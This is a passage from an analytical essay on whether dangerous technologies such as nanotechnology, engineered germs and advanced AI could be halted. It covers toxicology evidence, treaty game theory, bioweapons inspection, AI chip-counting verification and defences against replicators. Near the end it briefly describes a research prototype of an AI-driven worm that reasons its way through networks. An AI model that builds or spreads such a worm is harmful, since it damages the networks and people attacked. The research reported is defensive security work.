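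The academies did recommend one ban. Engineers were testing free nanoparticles as a way to clean polluted groundwater, and the academies wanted governments to prohibit this until research showed that the likely benefits outweighed the risks. Greenpeace had requested something similar, but wanted clear evidence of safety. Weighing benefits against risks can take account of the harm the pollution does if nobody cleans it up, so the academies' approach avoids Sunstein's objection.

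Their case against a moratorium also depended on research that mostly did not happen. They asked for a centre to study the hazards, costing £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years. In 2007 the government's Council for Science and Technology found that the government had been spending about £600,000 a year on the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials, roughly a tenth as much. ETC could fairly have objected that Britain rejected a moratorium and then failed to fund the research adequately.

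### What the animals showed

When the ETC Group wrote its April paper, the evidence on the safety of carbon nanotubes consisted of three small studies. Researchers in Warsaw put nanotubes into the windpipes of guinea pigs and after four weeks thought a health risk was unlikely. A NASA team found nanotubes more toxic than quartz dust, which gives miners silicosis. A DuPont team found them less toxic than quartz, with effects that seemed to lessen after two months. None of the teams looked beyond 90 days, and all delivered the nanotubes directly into the airways instead of letting the animals breathe them in.

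Nanotubes are long and thin, like asbestos fibres, so the worry was that they would cause the same diseases. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh injected 50 micrograms of nanotubes into the abdomens of mice, where the lining is similar to that around the lungs. Within a week, long nanotubes had caused inflammation and small masses of damaged tissue, as long asbestos fibres do, but short or tangled nanotubes had not.

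A Japanese team led by Tatsuya Kasai published a large study in 2016 of rats that inhaled nanotubes, a more natural route of exposure than injection. Groups of 50 male and 50 female rats breathed a stiff type of nanotube for six hours a day, five days a week, for two years. Lung cancers increased significantly in males at 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre of air and in both sexes at 2 milligrams, but not at 0.02. The middle concentration is 200 times the limit that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended for workers in 2013. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified this one type as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the others.

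The evidence on titanium dioxide, the sunscreen ingredient, is harder to interpret. In a 1995 study by Uwe Heinrich and colleagues in Germany, 32 of 100 rats that breathed very fine titanium dioxide for two years developed lung tumours, compared with 1 of 217 rats that breathed clean air. But the exposed rats breathed about 10 milligrams of titanium dioxide per cubic metre of air, enough to overwhelm their ability to clear particles from their lungs, and mice in the same study did not develop extra tumours.

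People put sunscreen on their skin and do not usually inhale it. In 2010 Brian Gulson and colleagues in Australia reported on 20 people who wore sunscreen containing a traceable form of zinc for five days at the beach. Some of the traceable zinc reached their blood, where it made up about a thousandth of all the zinc. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had entered the body as particles or had dissolved first.

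ETC was right to take the comparison with asbestos seriously, but less right about which particles to worry about. Vyvyan Howard, the toxicologist it commissioned to review the evidence, thought that a particle's size mattered much more than its composition, which would support a halt to all nanoparticles. Poland's results are evidence against this, because nanotubes of the same material had different effects depending on their length and shape. A general moratorium would have stopped work on the tangled nanotubes as well as the long ones.

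### The European Union's rules in 2025 and 2026

European law now puts much of the burden of evidence on manufacturers, without a moratorium. The law, known as REACH, took effect in 2007, and Parr had suggested it as a model when it was still a proposal. Only companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year have to register it, with safety data, before selling it. Since January 2020 they have also had to describe any nano-sized forms and provide data that cover them. This is weaker than the academies' recommendation, because the law still treats a nanoform as a version of a registered substance and not as a new one.

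The rules for cosmetics are stricter. Manufacturers have to label nanomaterials and usually notify the European Commission six months before they sell a product that contains them. After its scientific advisers raised concerns, the Commission banned several nanomaterials, including nanoparticles of copper, gold and platinum, and shops had to stop selling products with them by November 2025. But in July 2025 the Commission also proposed dropping the six-month notification as part of a plan to simplify chemicals law.

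Titanium dioxide shows how much the result depends on the standard of proof. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer rule out DNA damage from titanium dioxide used as the food colouring E171, in which up to half of the particles can be nano-sized. The EU banned E171 from food the next year, which is close to applying the strong rule. In 2023 an expert committee of the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization reviewed the colouring and saw no need to limit how much people eat.

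The EU had also labelled some titanium dioxide powders as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled, but companies challenged this in court and won. The judges found that the EU's experts had wrongly used the density of single particles when assessing Heinrich's rats. The particles clump into looser clusters, which take up more room in the lung, so the rats' lungs may have been more overloaded than the experts calculated. The EU's highest court upheld the ruling in August 2025. As of 2026, the EU bans titanium dioxide as a food colouring but still allows it in products applied to the skin.

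### From "if" to "then"

All of this evidence concerns materials that exist. ETC's demand to stop molecular manufacturing relied on a kind of reasoning that Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised as speculative ethics. A writer begins with a possibility, such as that *if* engineers build assemblers, *then* we will face runaway copying or mass unemployment. The writer then treats the "then" as a problem that needs a response today and drops the "if". ETC's heading "Not if but when", from January 2003, is a clear example of this reasoning.

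Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that anyone will build an assembler this century, and a 50 percent chance of disaster if someone does. The chance of disaster by this route is then 1 percent. A writer who forgets the "if" will treat it as 50 percent and may recommend measures that make sense only for a risk that high.

Nordmann also objected on practical grounds, writing that "ethical concern is a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures", in a passage quoted in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a blog post by the physicist Richard Jones. In 2003 people could worry about gray goo or about workers inhaling nanotubes, and only the second was happening. Nordmann criticised enthusiasts, too, for treating a hypothetical technology as certain. Someone who promises that assemblers will end hunger, and then calls any delay cruel, has assumed that assemblers can be built.

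This is a good objection to careless reasoning, but it does not show that people should ignore remote dangers. One percent is a large risk if the disaster would kill everybody. The German philosopher Armin Grunwald sensibly answered that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies as long as people make clear what knowledge it is based on. By that standard, ETC could have asked governments to study molecular manufacturing but had hardly any grounds for stopping it.

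### When evidence comes too late

The best reply to Nordmann is that by the time a danger is certain, it may be too late to act. Nordmann (2008) described a version of this argument, by the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in *No Future for Nanotechnology*. Complex systems such as ecosystems can absorb damage for years and then collapse at a tipping point, and Dupuy warned that "the alarm signals go off only when it is too late". He expected nanotechnology to create systems of this kind. Because he had so little faith in ordinary prevention, he wanted people to imagine a future terrible and believable enough to make them change course, which is close to the practice Nordmann criticised. But tipping points could be almost anywhere, so Dupuy's argument does little to help decide which research to stop.

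Asbestos is a more useful example because the dates are known. In 1898 British factory inspectors reported that it was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. The cancer it causes in the lining of the lungs usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure, so if a government waits for workers to fall ill before it restricts a similar fibre, people already exposed will keep dying for decades. This supports ETC's 2003 demand for safe-handling rules, made five years before the Edinburgh experiment. Masks and sealed cabinets were cheap, and laboratories could have stopped using them if the nanotubes had turned out to be harmless.

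Machine intelligence shows why remote possibilities should not be dismissed too quickly. In 2007 a machine that could prove famous open conjectures would have seemed as incredible as an assembler, and less than twenty years later such machines exist. Nobody could have known in advance which of the two would arrive first. Anything that copies itself may also give no early warning. When asbestos workers fall ill, most other people can still be protected, but the first clear evidence that a replicator can spread out of control might be that it is already doing so.

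## Could a worldwide halt be agreed and checked?

A replicator that escapes in one country can spread to the rest, so relinquishment would protect people only if nearly every country able to build one agreed not to. Many of Joy's critics thought this was impossible, for four main reasons. Countries and companies would refuse because they had too much to gain. Inspectors could not tell forbidden research from permitted research. Small laboratories could hide. And a system able to find them would need surveillance that a free society should not accept.

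How easily a halt could be agreed and checked depends on the technology. Almost every government has joined the treaty against biological weapons, for example, though nobody can reliably check that they comply. The largest AI data centres, by contrast, are hard to hide, but governments have not agreed to stop building them.

### Too much to gain?

The Extropian Max More replied to Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, May 2000). He wrote that the world's six billion people "do not and will not agree" to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread, even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, called giving up technological progress "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. The law professor John McGinnis (2010),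 in *Accelerating AI*, argued that AI gives countries a military advantage, so regulating the research would strengthen the worst governments.

Kurzweil's argument is about giving up a technology unilaterally. A company that stopped using computers while its rivals kept them would soon go bankrupt. If every company had to stop, they would all be poorer, but none would lose customers to the others. This is a reason to prefer a binding agreement to a voluntary one.

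The history of nuclear weapons is also less discouraging than More suggested. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Sweden gave up its programme before it had a bomb. Governments limited the spread through inspections, help with nuclear power, threats, and promises to defend their allies. More was right that agreement was never universal, and even nine owners of a self-replicating weapon might be too many. But countries did give up a very powerful weapon without waiting for everyone to agree.

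AI companies may be in a similar position. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei may still have meant what he said, because he might be willing to slow down only if his rivals do too.

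### When would two countries keep their promises?

Suppose two countries each promise to give up a dangerous technology. If both keep their promises, each gets 6 points, mostly for being safer. If one secretly continues while the other stops, the one that continues gets 8 points because it gains a military lead, and the other gets 0. If both continue, they are in an arms race and each gets 3 points.

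| | Country B stops | Country B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A stops** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **Country A continues** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If nobody can check whether a country has stopped, each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does. It gets 8 points instead of 6 if the other stops, and 3 instead of 0 if the other continues. So both continue and get 3 points each, like the two families competing for a college place.

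Inspectors might find a secret programme early enough for the other country to restart its own. If the probability of this is *p*, the cheat has a probability *p* of ending up in the arms race with 3 points, and otherwise gets 8. Its average score is 3*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 − 5*p*, which is less than the 6 points for honesty whenever *p* is above 40 percent. Inspection could therefore be good enough even if it missed half of all secret programmes.

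Inspectors would have to be better if the prize were bigger. If a secret lead were worth 20 points, *p* would have to be above 82 percent, and if it were worth 100 points, above about 97 percent. More's point about large gains therefore matters mainly because larger gains raise the standard that inspectors have to meet. A 10-point penalty for cheating would lower the 82 percent threshold to 52 percent. Inspectors also have to be quick, because the other country gains nothing if they find a programme the week before it succeeds.

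Even perfect inspections can't make countries sign a treaty. If one country expects another to stay out of the treaty and race, it is better off racing too. Both could stay in an arms race that neither wants, each waiting for the other to sign.

The table also assumes that the technology endangers only the country without it, whereas Joy feared things that would kill their makers as well. Suppose that a country that continues alone has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that lowers its score by 30 points. This reduces its average score from 8 to 5, so it would do better to stop if the other country stops, even without inspectors. The AI researcher Katja Grace made a similar point in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), arguing that nobody gains by winning a race to build a machine that kills the winner. If governments shared Joy's view of the danger, they would find a treaty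 much easier to keep than More supposed. A treaty still would not deter a lone attacker who wanted the disaster to happen.

### Nixon gives up germ weapons

Joy's main reason for hope was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which he called a "shining example of relinquishment". President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give them up whatever other countries did, and the Army then destroyed its stocks. Joy said the United States did this because such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy afterwards. That was part of the reason, since Nixon's advisers worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. But they also thought they were giving up very little, because germs act slowly and drift with the wind, and the United States already had nuclear weapons.

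After Nixon gave up biological weapons, American scientists went on studying the same germs to develop vaccines and protective equipment. His decision is therefore a good precedent for abandoning a weapon, but a poor one for abandoning a line of research in order to limit knowledge, as Joy wanted.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose, but it doesn't forbid research. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) points out that the convention binds 189 countries but has no independent inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

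The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, at first found this plausible. His team could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until the early 1990s, when it found that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant on the same day. By then a Soviet defector had told the British about the Soviet biological weapons programme, and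 President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

This weakens Joy's precedent. His critics worried about small hidden laboratories, but an enormous programme went unexposed for about fifteen years. The treaty may still have done some good. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. He may be right, though armies' doubts that germs were useful weapons probably helped too.

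### The inspectors who never arrived

In the 1990s members of the Convention began to negotiate a protocol to add inspections. Under the 2001 draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and international staff would have visited some of them and investigated suspicious cases. The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials said it would put trade secrets and defence work at risk without catching determined cheats.

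The United States rejected the protocol but remained a member of the Convention, and its diplomats were still negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty in August 2026. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, wrongly wrote that the country withdrew from the Convention in 2001.

After a long gap, members took up inspections again in 2022, when they agreed to set up a working group whose subjects include verification. In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025) reported in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the administration had taken no further action ten weeks later, and that no specialist expected AI to solve the problem by itself.

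By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the working group's draft report. That percentage overstates how close the talks are to success, because every member has to accept the whole text, and on the first day some delegations reopened passages they had already accepted informally. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes deep disagreement about exports, because some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment and others want to keep the right to refuse exports.

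The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all the members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could collapse without an agreement. The draft would create one body to follow scientific developments and another to help countries co-operate. It would also set up further talks on verification, but it would not introduce inspections.

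### Telling a vaccine from a weapon

Some specialists now think that no inspection system could verify compliance with the Convention because of the dual-use problem. Fluegel explained that the same equipment and methods can be used to make a medicine or a weapon, so an inspector may not be able to tell which one a laboratory plans to make. Governments can find it hard to distinguish defensive from offensive work in their own laboratories. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a potentially more dangerous form of anthrax. Both projects were meant to improve defences.

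Even fairly good inspectors would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 laboratories are secretly developing weapons, and that inspectors identify nine of them but also wrongly suspect 5 percent of the innocent ones. That would produce about 500 false alarms and nine real discoveries, so fewer than 2 percent of the suspected laboratories would actually be developing weapons. The treaty would not last long if each false alarm led another country to restart its own programme.

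Inspectors have had more success when they looked for supplies that did not fit a laboratory's stated purpose. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. But Iraq had to accept unusually intrusive inspections because it had lost a war. The imports also stood out because Iraq wanted to produce germs in bulk. Someone with a contagious virus would need only a small amount, because it would multiply in its victims.

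### Chemical factories and uranium mines

Countries have accepted much stricter checks on chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and a permanent organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to both. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, and inspectors had watched the destruction or checked the results.

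Chemical weapons are easier to inspect because poison gas does not reproduce. An army needs tonnes of it, and tonnes of particular ingredients that inspectors can measure and trace. The chemical industry helped design the checks so that they would protect its trade secrets, which suggests Joy was right that companies could accept inspection.

The system has still had failures. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but UN investigators concluded that its government attacked a town with the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member country, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared being inspected in return.

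The most ambitious plan of this kind dates from 1946, at the start of the nuclear age. A group of American officials and scientists concluded that inspectors could never keep up if every country ran its own uranium plants and merely promised not to make bombs. They proposed that an international authority own or control everything dangerous, starting with the mines. Any country that built its own uranium plant would then be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for.

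The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. Negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The two sides disagreed mostly about who should take the first risk, like the countries in the table that wait for each other.

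International ownership, the idea behind the Baruch Plan, could get round the dual-use problem only where a technology depends on something scarce. For biology, an international authority would have to own a large share of the world's medical laboratories. Nanotechnology would not be much easier, because the Ottawa team that places carbon atoms one at a time uses a kind of microscope found in many university physics departments.

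### Does AI need more than knowledge?

Hughes argued that inspectors would miss dangerous work in genetics and nanotechnology because it could be done in a very small laboratory. He thought the idea of a facility was "completely irrelevant" to AI, so governments would have to monitor the world's computer networks. McGinnis thought it would be very difficult to stop individuals from doing AI research. Joy believed much the same about all three technologies, since he thought people would need only knowledge to work on them.

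But training the most powerful AI models takes so many specialised chips that inspectors could look for those instead, which would be much easier than finding a single virologist's work. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 of them for three months and use as much electricity as roughly 35,000 American homes. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run ten times larger would need at least 200,000 chips.

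Most proposals for checking an AI agreement therefore begin with counting chips. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit put forward one of the most detailed. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, and the owner would have to show which training run had produced the snapshots.

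Random checks can be effective even when they cover few chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 1 percent of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that they miss the run is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. A 95 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating even if a secret lead were worth 20 points.

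The calculation works only for registered chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. The upper part of that range would be enough for a very large secret run. Inspectors would also need tools that nobody has yet tested between hostile countries. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends speeding up work on such tools so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements.

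Rising efficiency is a more basic problem. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A treaty that banned only training runs above 10^26 operations would have allowed most of them. California's AI safety law uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

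Negotiators could choose a lower limit, but they would have to keep lowering it. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a job that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in two years and 500 in four. An ordinary industrial building could power 500 chips. Joy's claim that knowledge is enough could therefore become truer of AI as methods improve.

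A treaty could try to prevent this by forbidding research into more efficient training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, included such a restriction in a draft treaty in 2025. But then governments would be limiting the pursuit of knowledge, as Joy wanted, and inspectors would have to monitor research as well as chips. It would help them that researchers need computing power to test ideas about training. For now, inspectors could catch the largest projects and slow the others by counting chips.

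### What would inspectors measure?

If the number of operations is a poor guide to what a model can do, an agreement could limit something closer to ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its basic training. A lower loss means better predictions. Companies would agree on limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

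Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Companies train models further after the basic stage by rewarding them for solving problems, which can make them much more capable without changing the loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported some of the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of general ability. Its o3 model had a higher, and so worse, loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored higher.

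Kaplan also warned that companies might learn to manipulate the measure. He preferred to combine several measures, including tests of finished models and outside auditors working inside the companies. That would give a better picture but require much more trust, because a rival country would have to let auditors in to test its unreleased models, whereas satellites can photograph its data centres without permission.

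### A camera round every neck

If a technology does not depend on scarce materials or machines, inspectors have to watch people. According to More, coercive enforcement would turn relinquishment from a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Hughes expected monitoring to be even more intrusive than nuclear inspection, but he still favoured it as part of his proposed global regulator. Objections to surveillance therefore apply to strict regulation as well as a ban.

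The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for such surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to taking balls out of an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons could have been one if they had been easy to make. Bostrom asked readers to imagine that anyone could have made a bomb by passing an electric current through metal placed between sheets of glass, in which case somebody among billions of people would have used one.

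From this Bostrom concluded that the world is vulnerable as long as governments have only a limited ability to stop individuals and to settle problems between countries. One of his remedies was extremely effective preventive policing. In his most drastic example, everyone wears a tag round the neck with cameras and microphones, and software reports suspicious activity to an officer, who can send the police. He described this system to show what it might take to survive a black ball, and did not recommend building it now.

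His conclusion follows if a black ball exists that anyone can use with ordinary materials. He could not show that one does, and every weapon of mass destruction so far has had a bottleneck, such as enriched uranium for a nuclear bomb or laboratory skill for a virus. Monitoring these bottlenecks is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone.

Mass surveillance could also cause a catastrophe, as Bostrom acknowledged. A government could use the system to watch every potential opponent as well as every potential terrorist, and might become impossible to remove. If the tags cut the chance of a devastating attack from 5 percent to 1 percent but created a 5 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship, they could easily do more harm than good. The people running the system, whom nobody would be watching, might also misuse the black ball themselves.

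### Is it inevitable anyway?

Kurzweil thought that arguing about whole fields was futile. He described nanotechnology as the inevitable result of a trend towards miniaturisation throughout technology, carried forward by countless projects with different goals. He wrote that if governments tried to abandon such a field, the work would continue underground.

His argument is partly right, because nobody could have stopped engineers from making things smaller without stopping most of electronics. But it supports only the claim that miniaturization in general was inevitable, not that any particular machine was. Chipmakers have kept shrinking transistors since 2000, and there is still no molecular assembler. Working in secret is also expensive. A secret group might be able to grow a virus, but it would struggle to hide a factory for advanced chips.

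A belief in inevitability can also be self-fulfilling. In the two-country table, A continues if it is sure that B will, and B reasons the same way about A. Each then sees the other's programme as proof that it was right. A similar belief helped to start the atomic bomb project, because many of the scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. When there was good evidence by late 1944 that it would not, Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

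In her 2022 essay, Grace listed technologies that people had slowed down or left undeveloped even though they were valuable and apparently feasible. Her examples included human cloning, geoengineering and some medical research. For nearly thirty years, an American regulation hindered the development of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Regulators, public disgust and the fear of losing money or a career were enough to hold these technologies back without a treaty or worldwide surveillance.

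Her list disproves the claim that people always build whatever they can, but it does not show that they would hold back from something as useful as AI. Many companies expect to get rich from AI and governments expect it to help them win wars, while hardly anyone expected either from cloning a person. The better comparison is with nuclear weapons, which a few countries were determined to have and many others gave up.

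Even if somebody will build the technology eventually, as believers in inevitability can still argue, a delay could be worth having. If a treaty held for thirty years before someone broke it, people would have had thirty years to prepare.

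## Would a halt leave people worse off or less safe?

A thirty-year delay would give people time to prepare, but it would also deprive them of any benefits the technology could bring in those years. Joy's critics raised three objections of this kind, often without distinguishing between them. They argued that a halt would deny people cures, food and wealth, that it would stop research on defences while rule-breakers continued, and that it would leave everyone exposed to natural dangers, such as pandemics, that the technology might have reduced.

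### Cures, food and wealth

Kurzweil asked whether anyone was ready to tell millions of people with cancer that scientists had abandoned all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same techniques. He also doubted that many people would want to return to the short, disease-filled lives of two centuries earlier. In his reply for the Extropy Institute, More called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity" and thought it unethical to hold back technologies that might end them.

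The harm a halt would do depends on how much research it stops. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved a sickle-cell disease treatment that edits the patient's own blood stem cells. Patients would not have this treatment if the world had given up genetic engineering in 2000, but they probably would if scientists had given up only work on engineered plagues and self-copying machines, as on the narrower reading of Joy's proposal.

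Even without a ban, delay can harm people. Scientists announced golden rice in 2000, the Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, and a court there blocked it in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of life to ten years of delay. Their figure assumes that farmers could have had the rice from the early 2000s, which is optimistic because the first version contained too little beta-carotene, the nutrient the rice was engineered to supply, and a much better version appeared only in 2005.

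Joy told Reiss that clean water would do more against disease than high-tech medicine. He may have been right about where additional money would help most, but clean water doesn't cure sickle-cell disease.

Suppose a ten-year halt holds back treatments that would have saved 100,000 lives a year, so a million more people die. If the halt also lowers by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people, it saves 80 million lives on average. If it lowers that chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it saves 800,000 on average, fewer than the million lost. The lost benefits are therefore a strong objection to a halt only if it barely reduces the danger.

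Max More would not have accepted this calculation. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge. I find this argument hard to follow, since extinction would also end the search.

### Who would work on the defences?

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor on the Foresight Institute's board, thought the problem might be too little technology. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, he suggested that dangerous uses might have the advantage early on but that people could probably contain them once the technology matured. He thought Joy's limits might slow the constructive uses and so lengthen the "window of vulnerability". Hughes argued similarly that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would also hinder the search for detectors, vaccines and antibiotics, while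 countries outside the ban carried on. The secret Soviet programme shows that countries that join a ban might carry on too.

Reynolds's argument works only if the threat already exists, or if somebody will create it during the halt. As long as nobody can build an assembler, there are no assemblers to defend against, and a halt that everyone obeyed would keep it that way. The argument is much stronger for genetics than for nanotechnology, because dangerous germs already exist.

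Governments can also exempt defensive work from a halt, as Nixon did in 1969, but allowing companies to develop vaccines doesn't ensure that they will. Hughes pointed out that drug companies see little profit in preparing for an attack that may never come, and that Project Bioshield, an American programme set up in 2004 to pay them for it, had trouble attracting them. Governments would have to pay for most of the defences with or without a halt.

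### Natural dangers

Hughes added that people also face apocalyptic risks from nature, such as SARS, avian flu and asteroids, and that over several decades giving up technology might be more dangerous than developing it. One natural disease, the influenza of 1918, killed perhaps 50 million people.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that natural dangers are unlikely to cause human extinction in the next century or two, because humans have survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. He warned that this record may make the risk look lower than it is, since people can only observe a history in which humans survived. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues at Oxford estimated that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. Even at that upper limit, the cumulative risk would take about 140 years to reach 1 percent.

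The threat of natural pandemics is a strong reason to continue vaccine research, but it does little to justify accepting a 1 percent risk of extinction from a new technology.

### Does defence have to be perfect?

Joy thought attackers would usually win. He wrote in *Wired* (2000) that destructive uses of nanotechnology are far easier to create than constructive ones. In the interview with Walker, he first demanded a perfect defence against nuclear weapons. That demand is nearly justified, because each missile that gets through can destroy a city. He then applied the same reasoning to viruses.

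A defence can fail quite often and still stop something that spreads. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and each would normally infect three others. If masks, clean air and vaccines prevent half of these infections, each person infects 1.5 others, and the tenth round of infection produces about 58,000 new cases. If they prevent 70 percent, each person infects 0.9 others, and the tenth round produces about 350. The outbreak shrinks as long as the defence prevents more than two-thirds of infections.

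The more easily something spreads, the larger the share of infections defenders have to prevent. If each infected person would infect 15 others, roughly as with measles, that share is more than 93 percent. Defenders also have to reach it nearly everywhere, or the disease will spread again from the places where they failed.

Joy's argument was stronger for new viruses. According to the Foresight Institute's *defending against replicating weapons*, an engineered mousepox virus killed every unvaccinated mouse and 60 percent of the vaccinated ones. A vaccine for a known disease may therefore fail against an altered version. Cleaner indoor air would still help against any airborne virus.

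### Computer viruses

Kurzweil's favourite example of a working defence was antivirus software. When computer viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they infected. He put the damage at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefits of computers and networks, though he didn't explain how he had calculated it.

Joy was less impressed, telling Reiss in 2003 that only luck had prevented someone from releasing a virus that erased people's disks. But the CIH virus had already done this on 26 April 1999, wiping data on hundreds of thousands of computers, many of them in South Korea and Turkey. The damage was serious, but computing recovered quickly. The costliest single attack since then was probably NotPetya in 2017. An American official put its damage at 10 billion dollars, roughly 0.01 percent of world output that year, so Kurzweil's estimate may not be far off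 for viruses alone.

Defenders have often had a fix in time and failed to use it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited in May. The worm still infected more than 200,000 computers.

A newer kind of worm may be harder to stop because it doesn't depend on one flaw. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) describes a prototype, built by researchers in Toronto and Cambridge, that uses a small, free AI model to work out a different attack for each machine. In week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines, it spread to an average of about 20. It exploited only known weaknesses, so installing security updates promptly would have blocked much of it. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* reports security specialists' view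 that real networks are messier and harder to spread through.

This record is a fair guide to dangerous software, including some AI, but a poor guide to plagues. Engineers can copy a software fix to millions of machines in hours. An owner can also wipe an infected computer and restore it from a backup, but nobody can restore a person that way.

Kurzweil anticipated this objection. He argued that because computer viruses rarely kill anyone, more people release them and society responds half-heartedly. A lethal replicator, he said, would provoke a far more intense response. That is probably true, but an intense response can still fail. Scientists identified HIV in 1983, and more than forty years of well-funded work have produced good drugs but no licensed vaccine.

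### Eleven months to a vaccine

Covid-19 is a better test, because the virus was a real replicator that killed people. Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and government scientists had settled on a vaccine design, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. On 8 December, Britain became the first country to give the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine to the public.

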